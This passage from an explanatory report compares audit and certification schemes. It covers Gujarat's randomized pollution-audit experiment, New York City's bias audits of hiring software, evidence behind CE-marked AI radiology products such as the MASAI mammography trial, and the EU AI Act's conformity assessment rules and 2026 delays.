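The results were starkest for suspended particles, an air pollutant that harms the lungs and heart. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59% did. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' repeat readings. Someone inventing a number would have reason to pick one that passes without standing out. The colleges also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported, so the auditors probably made up similar figures for some clean plants as well as dirty ones.

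The next table covers all the pollutants that the researchers compared. Its figures are rounded from their statistical estimates.

| Share of all readings | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit when the colleges measured | 56% | 62% |
| Within the limit according to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| Falsely passed | 29% | 5% |

False passes fell by about 80%. Under the old system, 44% of readings were actually over the limit, and auditors passed about two in three of those. Under the new system, they passed about one in seven of the readings that were over the limit.

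A pass on an audit report works like a conformity mark, so it also has a likelihood ratio. If auditors never failed a clean reading, a pass was about 1.5 times as likely for a clean reading as for a dirty one in the old system, and about 7 times as likely in the new one. This is rough, because pollution varies from day to day and the auditor and the college measured on different dates. But honest mismatches between their readings should go both ways, and these mostly favoured the plant.

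The terms of the job seem to have mattered more than whether the new system attracted better auditors. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked in both systems, and they reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them.

### Less pollution, mostly from the worst plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at most of the plants, including those that had never filed a report. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network the four economists belong to, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the small drop in air pollution could have been due to chance.

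A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11. They thought the extreme readings were genuine because the plants that produced them had a record of breaking the limits.

The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. The pattern of penalties explains why. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Honest audits therefore gave the dirtiest plants a reason to clean up, but plants slightly over the limit still had little reason to.

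The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, and they called these figures "far from definitive".

### Which change did the work

The experiment can't show the effect of each change, because every plant in the new system got all the changes. The researchers had 473 plants, too few to test each change separately.

They also doubted that the parts of the reform would work alone. With a flat fee and no repeat measurements, an auditor could take both the fee and a bribe. If plants still chose their auditors, the rewards of being known as lenient would work against the repeat measurements. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid the old prices, they would not have enough money to do the work.

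There is some weaker evidence on two of the parts, the accuracy bonus and the checks on auditors' work. In the new system, the pollution that auditors reported fell through the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began in the second. Something else could have changed at the same time, but there was no similar jump in the old system. Auditors in the old system also reported more accurately after a college had recently checked one of their plants. Both results suggest that checking auditors' work matters, but they provide little evidence about random assignment, the part of the experiment that other regulators copied.

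Two years is also a short time. The researchers warned that the engineering colleges might eventually start colluding with the auditors they checked.

### What Gujarat kept

In 2012 the board's leaders approved random assignment of auditors, a set fee and rechecks by academics, but they needed the High Court's permission, which they did not get until 2015. 3ie dates the reform to 23 January of that year. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the plant nor an official can choose one, and the plant pays a fixed price.

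The state did not keep the repeat measurements. According to 3ie, officials in 2019 were still reviewing the audit reports themselves instead of sending academics to the plants. A former official explained that the board had adopted the "practicable" suggestions and left the rest for later. Money, staff and the influence of existing auditors may all have played a part. The state therefore kept the half of the package with the least separate evidence, and the 80% fall in false passes came from the full package.

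Random assignment has lasted longer. The board's order for the 2020–21 audits, reproduced in Simpliance's *Gazette Notifications* (2020), still used it. The states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar schemes but did not adopt them. India's national audit rules of 2025 provide for random allocation of registered auditors, according to Govindarajan's *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, but companies can also hire auditors for their own compliance. Experts quoted in Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) thought the scheme's success would depend on the auditors' independence. Nearly half of the technical and other posts at India's state pollution boards were vacant, leaving few officials to check the auditors.

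### New York's bias audits

Many employers use software to score or rank job applicants. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has banned employers from using such a tool in hiring or promotion decisions unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tool.

The auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or in the outcome. But the employer still picks the auditor and pays the fee, as a Gujarati factory did before the experiment. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, points out that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Access is a particular problem because most employers rent the software, and neither they nor their auditors can usually see the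 vendor's code or training data. The city has no power over vendors based elsewhere.

### Reading an impact ratio

The law's measure of bias is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool screens 400 men and 200 women and selects 120 of the men (30%) and 45 of the women (22.5%). The impact ratio for women is 22.5 / 30 = 0.75. If the tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

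American regulators use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, to treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination that deserves a closer look. In this example, three more women would have raised the ratio to exactly 0.8. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

The ratio shows a gap in outcomes but not its cause. It doesn't show whether the rejected women were less qualified, or whether a human recruiter would have treated them better. It also covers only sex and race, so a tool that rejects everyone over 50 could score a perfect 1.

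Averages can also hide a gap. The rules let employers that use the same vendor's tool pool their data, as long as each contributes its own. In this invented example, two employers do so.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 80 of 200 (40%) | 50 of 200 (25%) | 0.63, for women |
| Employer B | 50 of 200 (25%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 0.71, for men |
| Pooled | 130 of 400 (32.5%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 0.92, for women |

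A woman applying to employer A would find a reassuring 0.92 on its website, although the tool selects that employer's female applicants at well under two thirds of the rate for men.

### 391 employers and 18 audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched 391 employers' websites in the autumn of 2023 for the audits and notices the law requires. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask what the search had missed.

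| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| No openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The sample leans towards companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the law was only a few months old, so the numbers may not hold for other employers or later years. The students also could not see notices that employers send only to people who apply.

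The study's title warns against concluding that about 95% of these employers were breaking the law. A missing audit has at least seven possible explanations. The employer may not use such a tool, may not have heard of the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor. It may have posted the audit somewhere obscure or told applicants by email, or it may have had the audit done, disliked the result and kept it private.

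The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The city took this to mean that the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. NYSSCPA (2024), the New York accountants' society, quotes Jacob Metcalf, one of the researchers, as saying that employers have "almost unlimited discretion" over whether the law applies to them. Of the 26 employers that completed the study's survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

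The audits that employers published looked very good, with nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups before the students began their search. It did not reply when the researchers asked about the report.

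An employer with a bad audit may save money by not publishing it. The city can fine the employer $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but a rejected applicant or a federal regulator could use a published ratio of 0.6 as evidence in a much more expensive case. The researchers could not prove that employers were hiding bad audits or rule out errors in the published ones. If employers do tend to withhold bad audits, readers can infer little about hiring software in general from a published ratio of 0.95.

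The law may still have done some good. One employer said it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York. That removes the software's bias, but the recruiters who take over may be just as biased, and nobody has to publish an impact ratio for them.

### The Comptroller's review

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mostly by waiting for complaints. This is a poor way to find violations because applicants often don't know that software has screened them. The Cornell researchers knew of no complaints at the time of their study.

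In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and reviewed employers' compliance. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same number and found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide. The department had the same problem as the students, with particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit (Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025).

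The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's note to clients from November, describes an agency with more money, more staff and a generally more aggressive approach under Commissioner Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that pursued TRUSTe. The extra staff should catch employers that plainly fall under the law and ignore it, but they will have a harder time with an employer that insists its recruiters give the score little weight.

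State lawmakers have proposed bills to close that loophole. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, reports that the bills would also let applicants sue employers and the companies that develop and sell the tools.

### Changing the auditor or publishing the audit

The Gujarat experiment changed auditors' incentives to report truthfully. New York's Local Law 144 mainly requires disclosure. Its auditors work on much the same terms as auditors did under Gujarat's old system, and no one repeats their measurements. There is no evidence that they invent numbers. The more visible problem is that bad results seem to go unpublished.

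Copying the Gujarat reform would only partly solve this. Even if the city assigned auditors at random and set their fees, an employer with an impact ratio of 0.6 could still decide that the law didn't cover its tool. Sending every report straight to the city would help more, because the employer could no longer commission an audit and then hide it. The reports also need to reach someone who can act on them. Gujarat's board could cut off a factory's electricity, and the plants that cleaned up were the ones most at risk of that. New York's reports go to job seekers, who can do little except apply elsewhere.

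Gujarat had a milder version of the silence problem. Each year between a quarter and just over a third of the plants in each group filed no audit, usually claiming that they were exempt, and the new system did not clearly change this. The dirtiest plants may have been the most likely not to file. But the researchers could visit a plant that had not filed and sample its waste water. Outsiders cannot check hiring software this way, because the employer and the vendor hold the data.

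*Null Compliance* therefore recommends defining the law's scope by what the software does, so that it covers any tool that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. It also proposes a single public collection of audits in a standard format. If the city also kept a list of the employers using such tools, a missing audit would then count against an employer, much as a missing CE mark counted against the Swedish electrical goods.

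## CE-marked AI software for reading medical scans

Software that reads medical scans can look for tumours on mammograms (breast X-rays), blocked arteries in the brain or broken bones, usually to help a radiologist, the doctor who interprets scans. European law treats it as a medical device, so it needs the CE mark. A hospital that rents the software is in much the same position as a New York employer, since the vendor holds the code and the training data. But hospitals keep old scans and know which patients turned out to be ill, so outsiders can test the software.

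All AI software for reading medical scans sold in Europe must carry the CE mark, so the mark cannot help buyers choose between products. It could still raise the minimum quality of products on sale if makers had to provide enough evidence to get it.

### One hundred products

Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues listed 100 products that had the CE mark by April 2020, then searched for peer-reviewed studies of how well each one worked (*Artificial intelligence in radiology*, 2021). They found none for 64 products and 237 papers for the other 36. Vendors had helped to fund or write roughly half of those papers.

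The researchers also asked who had checked the products. At least 32 were in class I, the lowest risk class, where makers certify their own devices, as toy makers do. Another 53 were in class IIa, which requires assessment by a notified body. For the remaining 15, neither the vendors nor public sources gave the class, so even specialists looking for the answer could not tell whether anyone outside the company had examined the product.

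Similar products were sometimes in different classes. A hospital comparing two programs that detect blocked brain arteries might find that both had the CE mark, although a notified body had assessed one and only the maker had assessed the other. Europe had no public database of certificates, so the researchers had to request them from the vendors, whereas the FDA publishes its decisions.

A product with no published paper may still have been studied. Makers of Class IIa products had to show a notified body some validation results, and some may have good data that they never published. But hospitals cannot see unpublished data, so published papers are often all they have to go on.

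### Six levels of evidence

Papers on medical software vary greatly in what they show. Van Leeuwen and colleagues sorted them with a six-level scale adapted from one that Fryback and Thornbury devised in 1991 for medical imaging. The examples in the table are for software that looks for breast cancer.

| Level | What the study measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the software works technically and could be used in a clinic | Does it give the same scan the same score twice? |
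| 2 | How accurate it is on its own | What share of known cancers does it flag? |
| 3 | Whether it changes the diagnosis | Do radiologists find more cancers with it than without it? |
| 4 | Whether it changes treatment or follow-up | Do more women get the right further tests? |
| 5 | Whether patients do better | Do fewer women die of breast cancer? |
| 6 | Whether society gains | What does each extra year of healthy life cost? |

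Software can do well at level 2 and fail at level 3. It might flag only the cancers that radiologists would have found anyway, or raise so many false alarms that radiologists start to ignore it.

Of the 100 products, 18 had at least one study at level 3 or above. The claim that 18 had shown an effect on care usually comes from this figure, but it is a generous reading. The scale classifies a study by what it measured, so a study that found no benefit would also count, and level 3 concerns the radiologist's judgement rather than the patient's health.

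The EU's 2017 device regulation requires the maker to specify and justify how much clinical evidence its product needs, rather than prescribing a level. The notified body then judges whether that is enough. The duty to run a clinical investigation seldom applies to scan-reading software, so evidence of accuracy on stored scans, which is level 2, is probably enough for many products. Outsiders can't check how often notified bodies ask for more.

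The regulation closed the self-declaration route for most new products. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review of the legal issues, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is now at least class IIa, and higher if a wrong decision could cause serious or irreversible harm.

Van Leeuwen's team argued that a demonstration of accuracy (level 2) may be enough for software that only measures something a radiologist would otherwise measure by hand, and that demanding more evidence would mainly raise the price.

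### The follow-ups

*Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025), from the same Dutch university hospital, repeats the count for the 173 products on the market in March 2023. The group's narrower review, *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* (Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2026), covers 16 products on sale at the start of 2025 that look for lung nodules, small spots that may be cancer.

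| Highest level of published evidence | 100 products, 2020 | 173 products, 2023 | 16 lung products, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No published study | 64% | 34% | 6 of 16 |
| Levels 1 and 2 | 18% | 35% | 2 of 16 |
| Levels 3 to 6 | 18% | 31% | 8 of 16 |

The share of products with published evidence rose across the market, and most of the change seems to come from older products catching up. Of the 85 products on sale in both 2020 and 2023, the share with at least one paper rose from 39% to 81%. By subtraction, only about half of the 88 newer products had one. So evidence is often published years after a product gets its mark, and a hospital that buys early has to do without it.

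The studies themselves did not improve as much. The share done without the vendor's involvement fell from 49% to 45%, and the share that followed patients forward in time, instead of using old scans, fell from 19% to 16%. Either drop could be due to chance.

None of the 60 studies of lung software measured whether patients did better, and only four tested the software prospectively. Germany's 2024 rules for lung cancer screening nevertheless require computer-assisted detection on every scan. According to *Commercially available artificial intelligence tools for fracture detection*, 7 of 21 fracture products had independent published studies in 2023, and none of those studies showed a benefit to patients.

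### A trial of 106,000 women

Breast screening has much stronger evidence. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) ran the MASAI trial in Sweden with public and charitable funding, and published the main results in *The Lancet*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening.

In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is standard practice in Europe. In the other group, software first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read the lower-risk mammograms, and two read the high-risk ones, on which the software had highlighted suspicious areas. The researchers followed the women for two years to count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one. The counts below come from the journal's announcement, which ecancer published as *AI-supported mammography screening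 results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An earlier analysis of the trial found that radiologists did 44% less reading for the AI group. They also found more cancers in that group without raising more false alarms, which is a very good result.

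The announcement also credited AI with cutting interval cancers by 12%, but this is less certain. Allowing for chance, the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial set out to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and it did. Hall (2026) reports in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* that the researchers acknowledged the trial was too small to show that AI-supported screening was better.

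The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% also needs careful interpretation, because the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, so those women were diagnosed earlier. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm, in which case treatment did not help. The next screening rounds should help show how many there were of each kind.

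### What the trial covers and the mark does not

The trial tested one product, Transpara 1.7.0, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. The women were attending routine screening at four Swedish sites, and their median age was about 54. The trial compared use of the software with the usual reading by two radiologists. A hospital manager can use these details to check how closely the local service resembles the trial, but the CE mark on the software does not include them.

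The trial used one type of mammography machine and moderately to highly experienced radiologists, which limits how widely its results apply. In a comment for Science Media Centre Spain (2026), the Barcelona radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez praised the trial's design but doubted whether the results would hold with other machines or less experienced staff.

They may not hold for other ways of using the software either. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how some screening services use AI as a third reader, so that a scan it flags can go to discussion even after two radiologists have cleared it. That might find more cancers, but it would not reduce the amount of reading radiologists do.

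Other companies' products differ even more from what the trial tested. By late 2024, Europe had more than 20 CE-marked AI products for breast imaging from 15 companies, according to van Leeuwen, quoted by Ward in *Week in Review*. When the Swedish MASAI trial's results came out, no other randomised trial of AI-supported breast screening had reported any (AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*).

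### A new version

Transpara 2.1 became available to clinics in December 2024, more than a year before the main results of the Swedish trial of version 1.7 appeared. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares the two versions on 117,709 old Norwegian mammograms. The software scores each mammogram from 1 to 10, and in the Swedish trial two radiologists read each one that scored 10.

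The new version was better overall. It gave 689 of the 737 cancers that Norwegian radiologists had found at screening a score of 10, up from 642 for the old version. But it also gave 963 of their 3,071 false alarms a 10, up from 774. On the 200 interval cancers, which radiologists most need help with, the two versions did about equally well, with 90 scores of 10 from the old version and 89 from the new.

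The totals are nearly identical, but the update raised the scores of 23 interval cancers to 10 and lowered those of 24 others from 10. It also lowered the scores of 11 cancers that the radiologists had found. Under the Swedish procedure, one radiologist instead of two would have read those 11 mammograms. An update can therefore help most women and still be worse than the old version for a few.

### A different machine

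The same version can also behave differently from one clinic to the next. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested the CE-marked product ProFound AI on 22,673 mammograms from Siemens, GE and Philips machines in eastern Switzerland (*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*). They chose the single score that worked best overall as the threshold for flagging a mammogram as suspicious.

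At that threshold the software missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on the Philips machines, but only 2 of 62 on Siemens and 2 of 20 on GE. Using a separate, lower threshold for Philips cut the misses there to 8. The software's licence covered all three makes, and neither the screening programme nor its radiologists had known about the difference. An executive of the vendor, iCAD, told the researchers that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which may explain the difference.

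The numbers of cancers are small, and the researchers simulated the software working alone, whereas iCAD sells it to assist a radiologist. A radiologist might have caught the cancers the software missed, or might have trusted its low scores and missed them too.

*Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* describes three AI systems with the opposite problem, so hospitals can't simply learn to distrust Philips machines. With a threshold set on Philips images, the systems found 13% to 33% fewer cancers on GE images. With a threshold set on GE images, their false alarms on Philips images rose by 63% to 442%.

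Testing on old scans does not always reveal such problems in advance. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Google's system at two London screening services that did not affect any woman's care. The researchers had set the system's threshold using scans from 2016. In its first weeks the system would have recalled 11.3% of women for further tests at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first radiologist recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After the researchers reset the threshold, the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

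### Cost, speed and closed files

Makers can fairly object that a trial for every product would be slow and expensive. The MASAI breast-screening trial took nearly five years from enrolling its first participant to reporting its main results, and by then the maker had replaced the software being tested. Few start-ups could wait that long for their first sale.

The tighter rules seem to have slowed the market. Antonissen and colleagues counted 44 new CE-marked radiology products in 2020, 24 in 2021, when the device regulation took effect, and four in 2022. They attribute the fall partly to the cost and delay the regulation added and partly to investors losing interest in a crowded market. The European Commission has proposed simplifying the regulation in response to the same concern about cost.

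A maker that has a trial also has a strong incentive to overstate the result. ScreenPoint's chief executive, Pieter Kroese, said that the MASAI trial showed "breast AI has crossed a critical threshold", according to Femtech Insider. The trial supports that claim only for one version of ScreenPoint's product, but competitors with the same CE mark could make it too.

Neither objection is a strong argument for keeping the evidence files closed. Some contents, such as details of the code, may be trade secrets, but the number of cancers a product missed on each make of machine is hardly one. Van Leeuwen and colleagues wanted the data behind each CE mark to go into EUDAMED, the delayed European database.

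Updates do not each need a five-year trial. The Norwegian comparison used existing scans and cancers that doctors had already diagnosed. It can show a hospital which cancers the update would rank lower, but not how radiologists will react to the new scores. The regulation already requires makers to monitor their software's performance after sale, but they do not have to publish what they find.

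## The EU AI Act's CE mark for high-risk AI

The EU AI Act of 2024 extends the CE mark, already used for medical software, to AI in fields that never had one, such as hiring, credit and policing. In most cases, the company that builds the system will assess it without an outside reviewer. No company has to use the new mark yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules that require it.

### Which systems count as high-risk

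The Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024, reprinted in the AGORA database of AI laws) treats two groups of systems as high-risk. One group is AI in products already regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I, which cover lifts, toys and medical devices, among other things. Such a system is high-risk if it is the product itself or a safety component of it, and the product law requires an outside check.

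Whether a system belongs to the other group depends on what people use it for. Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics (such as recognising faces in a crowd), critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and courts and elections.

The provider, meaning the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, must meet seven requirements. It must manage the system's risks throughout its life. It must use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, and check them for biases. It must write a technical file, make the system keep logs, give customers instructions for use, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The system must also reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The requirements are short and general,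 like the essential requirements for toys.

A provider can also decide that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already done, or does preparatory work for a human assessment. A program that converts CVs into a standard layout might qualify. An Annex III system that profiles people, for example by evaluating their work performance or behaviour, is always high-risk.

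No outsider has to agree with a provider's decision that an exception applies to its system. The provider documents its reasoning before sale, shows it to an authority on request, and registers the system in a public EU database. This is better than New York's hiring law, under which an employer that decides the law doesn't apply to its software leaves no record of that decision. But the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law of July 2026, removed two items from the registration form, including the short summary of the provider's reasons. The public will be able to see which exception a provider claims but not why it thinks the exception fits.

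### Two routes to the mark

Article 43 sets out the procedures, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 43* is an annotated copy of it. Under internal control (Annex VI), which does not involve a notified body, the provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act, that its technical file shows the AI system meets the requirements, and that its design process and later monitoring match the file.

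Under Annex VII, a notified body assesses both the quality system and the technical file. It gets full access to the training and test data, and must run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the provider's. If all other checks prove insufficient, it can ask for access to the model itself. After certification, it audits the provider periodically and may test the system again. These duties are considerably more extensive than TÜV's were at PIP.

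| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometric system that follows harmonised standards in full | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Any other biometric system | A notified body |
| The other seven areas in Annex III | The provider |
| AI in a lift, medical device or other product in Section A of Annex I | Whoever the product's own law requires |
| AI in a car, a plane or, since July 2026, a machine (Section B) | Whoever the sector's own law requires, outside the AI Act's procedure |
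| General-purpose model | Nobody, because models get no CE mark |

A provider of a biometric system can assess itself if harmonised standards cover the requirements and it has applied them fully. It needs a notified body if the standards do not exist, if it has applied only part of them, or if the Commission has published one with a restriction. Nearly the same rule applies to toys. If the standards bodies fail to deliver the standards, the Commission can write "common specifications", which are treated like standards for this purpose.

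The provider normally chooses its notified body. When police, immigration or asylum authorities are going to use the system, the market surveillance authority that oversees them acts as the notified body instead (Zenner, 2024). This removes the commercial pressure on the assessor, but it means one part of the state examines another part's purchases.

AI in a Section A product goes through the product's usual assessment, with the AI Act's requirements added. A company that can self-declare its product's conformity by following harmonised standards can still do so only if it also follows harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

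The Act covers general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPTs and Google's Gemini, in a separate chapter, and the Commission supervises their providers' compliance. A company that builds a hiring tool on one of these models needs the CE mark for the tool, but the mark does not certify the underlying model.

### A CV-screening tool from classification to update

Suppose a start-up sells employers a tool that gives each CV a score from 0 to 100 for a particular job. It built the tool on another company's language model.

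| Step | What the start-up does | Where an outsider looks |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Finds "analyse and filter job applications" in Annex III. It cannot claim an exception, because scoring applicants is profiling | Nowhere |
| Risks and data | Lists what could go wrong, such as marking down career breaks, and examines its training data for bias | Nowhere |
| Testing | Chooses its metrics and thresholds, then tests the tool against them | Nowhere |
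| Paperwork | Sets up a quality system, writes the technical file and keeps it for ten years | An authority can ask for the file |
| Assessment | Checks its own quality system, file and design process under Annex VI | Nowhere |
| Declaration and mark | Signs the EU declaration of conformity and shows a digital CE mark in the tool | Employers can see the mark, without a notified body's number |
| Registration | Enters the tool in the EU database, with the declaration and instructions for use | Anyone can read the entry, but nobody approves it |
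| Use | Monitors the tool and reports serious incidents | An authority can investigate |
| Update | Decides whether the change requires a new assessment | Nowhere, unless an authority disagrees |

The start-up can't do all of this alone because it doesn't know how the language model was trained. The Act requires a written agreement specifying the information and technical access that the model's supplier will provide. The 2026 amendments added fines for companies that neglect this duty.

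Registration is more promising than the mark. The provider has to upload the tool's instructions for use to a database, and the instructions must state the tool's level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. A rival, a journalist or a trade union could therefore compare the start-up's claims with what the tool does, which was impossible for most of the 100 radiology products. (The database covers only Annex III systems, so it won't include scan-reading software.) Unlike New York employers, the start-up does not have to publish impact ratios, and it has to state the tool's performance for particular groups only "when appropriate".

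Job applicants are the people most likely to be harmed, but they never see the mark. The employer must tell them that it uses a high-risk system to help decide about them. An applicant who suspects discrimination can complain to the market surveillance authority, which has stronger powers than toy inspectors have. The authority can demand the training data and, as a last resort, the source code. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

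Suppose the start-up then replaces the language model with a newer one. It needs a new assessment if this is a "substantial modification", a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the tool's purpose. A new model would probably count, since the old test results no longer apply. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the start do not count. This exemption is sensible for small adjustments, but it gives providers a reason to write broad plans. The start-up also makes the first judgement about whether its own update is substantial, and the Norwegian mammogram case showed that an update can improve the average while making some cases worse.

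### The position in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

| Rules for | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring and biometrics | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council attributed the delay to late standards and late appointment of national authorities, which would have made compliance much more expensive.

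A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit before the new date can also keep selling the same model without the mark until it significantly changes the design. A CV tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay unmarked for years, but if the customer is a public authority, the provider must comply by 2 August 2030. Buyers will find a missing mark harder to interpret on AI than on Swedish electrical goods, where it was a strong warning, because an unmarked CV tool may be either illegal or old enough to be exempt.

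In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the two main European standards organisations, for AI standards by April 2025. When they missed that deadline, the Commission moved it to August 2026, according to a presentation by the Council of the EU. In October 2025 the organisations agreed to speed up the work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if the public consultation on a draft goes well, they can skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version.

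The first harmonised standard was EN 18286, on quality management, which has had that status since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated a week later, reports that all the others were still in development. The Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

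CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls this a significant milestone, but the standard covers how a provider organises itself, not how well its system works. PIP's approved quality system gave the same kind of assurance. Following the standard also doesn't let a maker of facial recognition software avoid a notified body, because that depends on standards for the system itself, covering requirements such as data and accuracy. If the rules applied today, every new biometric system would need a notified body.

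It is unclear how many notified bodies governments have designated under the Act. The number is probably small, since a country must first appoint an authority to designate them, and the Omnibus attributes the delay partly to slow national governments. The Omnibus also introduced codes that state what each body may assess, including three for biometric systems and others for technologies such as generative AI and agents. A buyer could use these codes to catch a body working outside its field, like the Polish machinery certifier whose name appeared on mask certificates.

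The Omnibus also changes who hires the examiner in one narrow case. If a company builds a biometric system on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office supervises the system. The company applies to the Commission for the assessment, and the Commission delegates the work to a notified body, which can lose the job immediately if it does poor work. The company still pays the notified body directly, and the Omnibus, unlike Gujarat, does not require random assignment.

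Medical devices stayed in Section A when machinery moved to Section B, so scan-reading software that needs a notified body's assessment will also have to meet the AI Act's requirements from August 2028. Bodies designated for medical devices can check those requirements if their independence and AI expertise were assessed when they were designated. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

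The Commission must also decide by August 2027 which AI requirements to limit where product laws already give equal protection. Its December 2025 proposal to simplify the medical device rules would take those devices out of Section A too.

### Can anyone fail "appropriate accuracy"?

A laboratory can fail an FFP2 mask because the standard sets a figure for filtration. The AI Act sets no figure for accuracy and doesn't specify how to measure it, so the start-up has to choose both the measure and the figure. These choices matter. In the invented table below, three tools sort the same 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 are suitable for the job.

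| | Suitable applicants shortlisted | Unsuitable applicants shortlisted | Applicants sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 60 of 100 | 40 of 900 | 92% |
| Tool B | 90 of 100 | 150 of 900 | 84% |
| Rejects everyone | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 90% |

If the start-up measures the share of applicants sorted correctly, tool A ranks first and a program that rejects everyone ranks second. If it measures the share of suitable people found, tool B is far ahead. Tool A could also shortlist 40 of the 50 suitable men and only 20 of the 50 suitable women without changing its 92% score.

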